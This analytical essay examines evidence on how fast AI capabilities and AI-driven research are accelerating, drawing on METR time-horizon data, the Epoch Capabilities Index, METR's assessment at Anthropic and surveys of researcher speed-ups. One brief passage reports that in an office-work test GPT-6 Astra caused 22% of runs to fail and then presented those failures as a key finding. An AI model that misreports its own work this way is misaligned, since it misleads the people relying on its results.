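A ten-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. The agent usually needs less time than that. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a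 third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### The record from 2019 to 2026

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and revised the doubling time to 196.5 days over the whole record, but only 130.8 days from 2023 on. In a LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

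In December 2025, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The intervals are this wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to find the newest agents' limits. The set contains few very long tasks, and a larger share of their completion times are guesses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

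On 20 November METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The main results, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A rough check supports that rate. The horizon rose from five hours to 40, or three doublings, between results that METR published 11 months apart, which makes one doubling every 3.7 months.

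### How long a change of pace can stay hidden

Suppose a government wants to know whether horizons are doubling every four months or every seven. The faster trend gains a quarter of a doubling each month and the slower one a seventh, so they drift apart by

$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{7}\approx 0.107\ \text{doublings a month.}$$

The Mythos interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans $\log_2(55/8.5)\approx 2.7$ doublings, or about 1.35 on each side of its midpoint. Two trends that start together take $1.35/0.107\approx 12.6$ months to move that far apart. Until then, a single reading as uncertain as this one could fit either trend. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, it would take 17 months.

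A complete stall would show much sooner. If horizons stopped growing, they would fall behind the four-month trend by a quarter of a doubling each month, and the gap would reach 1.35 doublings in just over five months.

Officials needn't rely on a single reading, though, because the trend is much more certain than any one point on it. All the agents attempt the same tasks. If METR picked tasks that are unusually easy for AI given their length, every horizon would be too long, perhaps by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, that adds one doubling to every point, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The doubling time depends only on the slope, so the shared error doesn't affect it. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the slope more than any model's horizon.

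*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took to complete tasks, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

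This can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the shared errors cancel completely, each model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings (about 23%), and a notable model comes out every six weeks. Six models over seven and a half months would then separate a four-month trend from a seven-month one by slightly more than the usual threshold of two standard errors. Nine models over a year would separate them by four standard errors.

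Errors that affect only the long tasks don't cancel. Only the newest models are near their limit on tasks of a day or more, so a mistake in the lengths of those tasks shifts the latest points but not the older ones, which can create or hide a bend in the graph. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the graph would understate recent growth.

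Some of the speed-up in time horizons after 2023 may come from the scale used to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the leading models passed through this easier range just as the doubling time seemed to shorten. But the easier range can't explain the growth in 2026, when horizons had already passed five hours.

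*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection about the ECI's units to every measure of AI ability, so even a perfectly straight line on METR's graph may not show that ability itself is growing steadily. Officials can reduce the problem by checking whether several measures with different flaws change pace at the same time.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and critics object that most paid work is nothing like this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's graph with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

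The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, real work trails the benchmark by about 20 months, and a fast world arrives a little later than the graph implies. If the gap keeps widening, ability at real work is growing more slowly than the graph implies, and a slow world becomes more likely. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

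Four months is a short time for settling this. If task length doubles every four months, it will be only about 35% greater after four months than if it doubles every seven. Employees probably also give harder work to better agents, which would hold down the success rate much as it does on GitHub.

Some of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI base task lengths on different people's working times. METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor a 40-hour week would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. If OpenAI measured its tasks by the time its own staff would need, its agents' near-even record on tasks of two to four hours roughly matches METR's one-week horizon.

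Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau. That supports the view that the gap is stable. But the evidence covers only models up to early 2025, and software could score even the messy tasks. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

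The gap might widen because much of the recent progress in code and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check the answer, and developers find it hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a harder test from the November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

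The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

That is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tidy software tasks, but it doesn't show that progress sped up. Each project is graded pass or fail, so a model that improves steadily at everything can fail nearly all of them for years, then quickly start passing many once it reaches the standard typical clients expect.

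*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored them by the share of requirements they met. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. That score still counts as failure, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

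In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch has also handed part of one job to AI. Its staff now use AI to make basic charts, and it dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If other jobs follow this pattern, the economic effect will stay small while scores rise towards the required standard, then grow quickly once they reach it. A government that watches only for completed automation would miss most of the rise in scores.

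### The trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a partly independent check, since it draws on many benchmarks outside software. Its frontier, the best score at any given time, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up on METR's graph is unlikely to be only an artefact of METR's scale. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year.

The scores from autumn 2026 are above that trend. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 169. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixed at 150, came out in August 2025, so at the old pace the top score would have been 167 or 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's score is more than five months ahead of the trend.

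This acceleration is uncertain. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier rose about 19 points a year, but the rate is 16 if the calculation stops in October, at 169. A single month therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent acceleration. Scores also change after publication. Lee's earlier figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were two or three points lower, and because GPT-5's score stays fixed, a revision of that size changes the measured pace by about two points a year. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a clearer speed-up, of 1.9 times, on Anthropic's internal version of the index.

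### A steady line, a bend or a stall

If horizons keep doubling about every four months, a government learns little about which world it is in. People who expect a slow world can accept that agents will complete longer software tasks, because they think the obstacles lie elsewhere, while those who expect a fast one can reply that AI hasn't yet taken over enough of the research to change the pace. A steady trend is more useful for estimating dates than for judging takeoff speed, which depends on whether growth speeds up or slows down. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 5.6 doublings above a 40-hour week. Horizons would reach it in late 2028 if they doubled every four months, and in early 2030 if they doubled every seven.

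In a fast world, the trend should eventually bend upward, but a gentle bend is hard to see. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, horizons are only about 30% longer than if every doubling took four months. The gap takes 19 months to reach 1.35 doublings, which is the uncertainty in the Mythos reading, and by then progress is nearly twice as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued, horizons would become infinite after 40 months.

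Growth in the length of tasks that agents complete can speed up in a slow world too. One plausible cause of the 2024 speed-up is that developers began spending far more computing power on reinforcement learning, from a very low base. This doesn't require automated research. Developers can multiply that spending quickly only until it takes up a large share of their budgets, and then growth in task length could return to its old pace. A new set of tasks, or another range of task lengths where longer tasks are barely harder, could also make the trend steeper.

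A year without growth in task length would be strong evidence for a slow world, provided the models themselves had stopped improving. In mid-2026, METR's graph was flat because METR had run out of tasks. The graph also covers only public models, so it could flatten because companies were not releasing their best systems.

The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses about what METR's graph will show over one year. The last column starts from a 30% chance of a fast world.

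| Trend over a year | Probability in a fast world | Probability in a slow world | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a fast world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Clear upward bend | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 56% |
| Stall or marked slowdown | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 11% |

An upward bend would be much more convincing if judgement-heavy work sped up too, because neither a flaw in METR's scale nor a boost limited to checkable tasks could easily explain both. If the probability of seeing both were 0.3 in a fast world and 0.03 in a slow one, the ratio would be 10, and seeing both would raise the chance of a fast world from 30% to 81%. In November 2026 there was still little evidence of both. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, compared with an average of 4.3 months since 2023, but that difference is too small to distinguish from error within a year. Scores on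 messier work were rising fast, but over too short a period to show whether the pace had changed.

Governments could improve this sign cheaply by paying for new tasks before the old ones run out. METR added no new model to its graph for about six months in 2026, and at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would have more than tripled in that time. The most valuable additions would be regular tests of old and new models on the same tasks, and tasks that take several weeks, need human judges, and have been timed with people who know the work.

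## How much of AI research is automated, and can outsiders measure it?

A fast world depends on a feedback loop in which AI does some of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does more of it. Time horizons and the ECI measure the loop's output, but they can also rise faster because a developer bought more chips or found one good technique. Research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do, measures the loop itself, so it is the most direct sign of which world a state is in. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes some economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

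When AI takes over research tasks, researchers work faster, so algorithms and the models built with them improve faster. But this progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because research also needs experiments and models also improve through more computing power. On the assumptions explained below, doubling researchers' speed would make models improve only about 20% faster. Someone inside a laboratory would therefore notice the change in researchers' work well before anyone could see it in benchmark scores.

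Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which publishes some figures itself and in 2026 let METR examine its internal records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but never tried the models and had not asked to.

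Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those that software or another model can grade), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if this acceleration factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

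This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain. Whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly matters for forecasting. If the old pace is 14 points a year and a jump adds 12, progress that year is 26 points, an acceleration factor of almost 1.9. The next year would bring 14 points if the jump was a single event, or another 26 if the pace had changed lastingly. Forecasters can distinguish the two only by using models that come after the jump, which outsiders see late or never.

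### How firm is the factor of 1.9?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

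Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. The frontier on Epoch's public index has also risen about 1.4 times as fast since GPT-5 as before.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores a better guide to real ability. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than the others did. For a government watching for AI that speeds up AI research, one company where AI has doubled the pace would be more alarming than an industry average of 1.4, since other developers could presumably learn to do the same.

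METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the increase over the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be right about their own part of the company.

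METR's judgment also rests on evidence that nobody else can check. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers accelerate. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

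Trust in METR probably supports its case better than the published numbers do. METR has a good record of publishing awkward results, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

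### Two risk reports and a threshold

Anthropic's own published assessments had been more reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the report's section on automated research, in which it agreed with this conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered nearly uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

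METR's more important objection was that the argument ignored how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for the moment when AI can replace a researcher may miss years of acceleration, or months if AI progresses quickly. METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release. This reasoning is sound for a model that turned out to be harmless, but it would not help with a dangerous one because the evidence comes only after release.

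By August 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on its task-based tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that the best of these tests had saturated and that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction. According to the public report, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but had not doubled its pace.

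Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Less than 2" was true of that number, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

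The number 2 has a special status in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company commits itself to precautions as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the relevant threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects two things:

- Overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
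- The cause is plausibly AI, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's factor of 1.9 doesn't correspond exactly to this rule. METR compared the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a relatively slow period for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. A faster baseline would make the factor smaller. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, and a baseline without that help would make the factor larger.

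METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already met the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on anything it had observed in current models.

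If METR's suspicion about July is right, the announcement came almost four months after the event, which is long enough for agents' time horizons to double. A threshold that counts expected progress should give earlier warning than one based only on observed progress, but in this case the company cited expected progress only after outsiders had published their estimate of what was already happening.

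### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra argues that if AI doubles overall research progress, that implies a far larger effect among the researchers themselves. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her derivation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

She begins by treating compute as a separate input. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms:

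$$\text{effective compute}=\text{training compute}\times\text{compute multipliers}$$

A compute multiplier is an improvement that gets the same result from less computing power. Researchers find compute multipliers, while training compute grows because the company buys more chips. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the multipliers have to supply all of the acceleration. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from multipliers, and $a$ the factor by which overall progress has sped up. The multipliers must then improve faster by a factor of

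$$r = 1+\frac{a-1}{s}$$

With $a=2$, the factor is 3 if multipliers previously supplied half of the progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, in a simple economic formula known as Cobb-Douglas:

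$$\text{rate of discovery}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, making discovery $r$ times faster takes $r^2$ times as much labour. A factor of 2 to 3 in the speed multipliers therefore means a factor of 4 to 9 in labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, and when they work faster they run out of them sooner. Growth in staff and stocks of chips used to make up for this, but that growth has stayed at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold to allow for several months of this, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

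A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose research effort, meaning labour and experiments combined, used to grow by 50% a year, just enough to keep discovery at a constant pace. At 2.5 times that pace, the easy ideas run out 2.5 times as fast, so effort has to grow by a factor of $1.5^{2.5}\approx 2.8$ a year. Over six months that is a factor of 1.66, of which hiring and new chips supply only 1.22. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.36 through labour alone. Because effort grows only with the square root of labour, AI must supply $1.36^2\approx 1.8$ times as much labour, which raises the original multiple of $2.5^2=6.25$ to about 11.5.

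Cotra describes the tenfold labour as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Ten times the staff would not have the same effect, because people get in one another's way and have to wait for one another's results. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

The estimate depends heavily on the acceleration factor used. The table applies her first two steps to four of METR's figures. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration in each case and that multipliers previously supplied half of the progress. It leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

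| METR's analysis | Acceleration factor | AI's effect on the pace of compute multipliers | Implied labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| All developers | 1.4 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.0 times | 16 times |

The range widens from less than threefold at the start to twelvefold at the end. The result also depends on the weight given to labour. Speeding up the multipliers by a factor of 2.5 would take only 4.6 times as much labour if labour counted for 60% of discovery instead of half, and almost ten times as much if it counted for 40%.

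If experiments were a strict bottleneck that no amount of extra thinking could relieve, Cotra's formula would fail. METR's attribution would fail too, because faster labour could not have doubled the pace of progress. If the pace did double and AI played a large part, then faster researchers must be able to partly make up for scarce experiments, perhaps by designing better ones.

The 20% mentioned earlier comes from the reverse calculation. If AI only doubled the speed of researchers, discovery would be $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.4$ times as fast. With multipliers supplying half of progress, models would improve 1.2 times as fast, which METR's method could hardly detect. By the time benchmark scores clearly show an acceleration, the way researchers work will already have changed greatly.

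### An estimate from merged code

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated a lower bound for the same quantity in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (had accepted into the company's shared software) eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. But Kwa found that under all the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

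The Cobb-Douglas formula helps explain why. If coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times the code gives $8^{1/3}=2$ times the output. With a weight of one-half, it gives 2.8 times. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises to 1.6 times with the first weight and 2 times with the second.

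If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their code output, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold rise would be impossible. A reader replying to Kwa on LessWrong pointed out that code output could still exceed this limit, because people may write code that adds nothing once writing it takes almost no effort. Another objection in the discussion was that easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

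Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His result is still useful as a rough lower limit. His spring figure of "more than double" is compatible with Cotra's tenfold in October, but also with the 2.7 in the table's row for all developers. In Steve Newman's slow scenario, described earlier, AI already doubles researchers' pace, so Kwa's figure does little to distinguish a slow scenario from a fast one. A confirmed tenfold speed-up would be strong evidence for a fast one.

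### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The economists dispute whether it will compound. AI can make research much faster without setting off a runaway process, because each improvement might not speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

Writing in METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going by itself.

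Suppose AI does all the research labour, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If labour and experiments are weighted equally, research effort rises by a factor of 1.41. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much more effort each doubling needs than the last. If the next doubling needs 1.3 times as much effort, it arrives in $1.3/1.41\approx 92\%$ of the time, and the one after that takes less time still. If it needs 1.6 times as much effort, it takes 13% longer, and progress gradually slows.

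Better algorithms may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, which strengthens the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. More chips help in either case. But a government can't tell from an acceleration factor of 2 whether a company's progress will keep accelerating, because AI could double the pace by taking over a large batch of routine work, after which the gains would tail off. Tracking the factor over time would be more informative. If Anthropic's was 2 in 2026 and is still 2 in 2027, measured against the same baseline, the loop is only just making up for new ideas getting harder to find, while a rise to 4 would mean that each round of progress is speeding up the next.

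### Surveys, shares of code and controlled trials

Companies more often publish simpler measures of automation, which are harder to interpret. The most common is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself* put this at more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from single digits before February 2025, according to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026). In August the company called the share a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

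The share of code written by AI was an informative sign while it was rising from 5% to 80%, because it showed that agents had become useful for ordinary engineering. Further increases add little information. If coding was 40% of the work and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, the work as a whole goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding, the work would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Any further acceleration has to come from the other 60% of the work, which this measure doesn't cover.

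Staff surveys cover the whole job, but they depend on how well people judge their own speed. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped them up, and the average for October was about 12 times. Cotra remarks on how closely this matches her tenfold figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People answering such a poll may think of the tasks they hand to AI and forget the hours spent in meetings or waiting for a training run. Brinsa adds that a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still get nothing worth keeping from any of them.

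The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed is a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In a follow-up described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), code written by agents often passed automatic tests but rarely held up when a person reviewed it, which may explain this result.

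The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now almost two years old, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't speed up programmers. METR published an update in February 2026, with data from late 2025. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. METR believed the true effect was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either didn't take part or didn't submit the tasks where it helped them most.

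Controlled trials are therefore losing their control group just as the effect becomes large. They also take months, and they study only outside developers' coding, which is one part of AI research. Their finding about self-assessment is still useful, because developers in 2025 overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, the twelvefold speed-up they reported in the poll would really be eightfold, which is still very large. However, nobody knows whether the error is still the same size when most of the work consists of supervising agents.

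METR has tried to find substitutes for trials. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by METR's technical staff to put an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts record what people did with AI, so the method depends less on their impressions. It gives an upper limit because people use AI for many things they would never have done by hand, and counting the time those would have taken overstates the savings. Laboratories hold vast numbers of such transcripts and could run the same analysis every month.

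### Objections to a fast-world reading

METR's assessment covers a single company, and the factor for all developers is lower, so it is unclear how far the acceleration extends. Anthropic also invited the evaluators while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A report that AI is building better AI might attract investors or frighten regulators, so it isn't obvious whether such a finding would have helped the company. Because of the redactions, fewer people could correct any mistakes.

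The acceleration may also be confined to work that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that it could be overstating its findings if progress on messier tasks hasn't sped up. A laboratory that concentrates on reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks a computer can grade, could double its benchmark progress while its models' ability at open-ended work improved at about the same rate as before. The AECI has the further problem that many of its benchmarks are close to saturation.

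METR found in October that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. People still used their own judgment to choose research problems, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends.

Anthropic's June report gives some idea of how far that line had moved. According to 智东西, agents in one safety project proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. That project had a score to maximise. In a test closer to judgment, the model had to choose the next step from real research records, and its choice beat the human one 64% of the time. A model that can do this is already useful for steering research, but choosing the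 next step within a project is easier than deciding whether the project deserves a year of a company's computing power.

If judgment and experiments are the real limits, progress should slow as AI finishes taking over everything else. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against slow progress, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

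Suppose a government starts with a 30% chance of a fast world, and a doubling of progress caused mainly by AI had a 50% chance of happening by late 2026 in a fast world and 10% in a slow one. If the government were certain that the doubling had happened, the likelihood ratio would be 5 and the chance of a fast world would rise to 68%. But suppose the government has only an assessment like METR's, which had a 25% chance of appearing even without a doubling, because of a slow baseline or benchmarks that overstate the newest models' abilities. The ratio then falls to 1.9, and the chance rises only to 45%. Seeing the redacted evidence would add roughly 23 points if it confirmed the doubling.

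### What outsiders can measure without permission

Some AI research is done in public, where anyone can count who contributed what. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions made by humans and agents. The contest rewards the same skill as a search for compute multipliers, and it records the date of every improvement. But a trick that saves seconds on a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the laboratories have no reason to enter their best systems or reveal their best ideas.

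In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush took a broader approach, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A surge in mathematical proofs is good evidence that AI can do research in fields where a computer can check the result. It is only indirect evidence about the loop of AI improving AI, because a new theorem doesn't improve the next model. Discoveries in algorithms are more direct evidence, but companies have good reason to keep the valuable ones secret.

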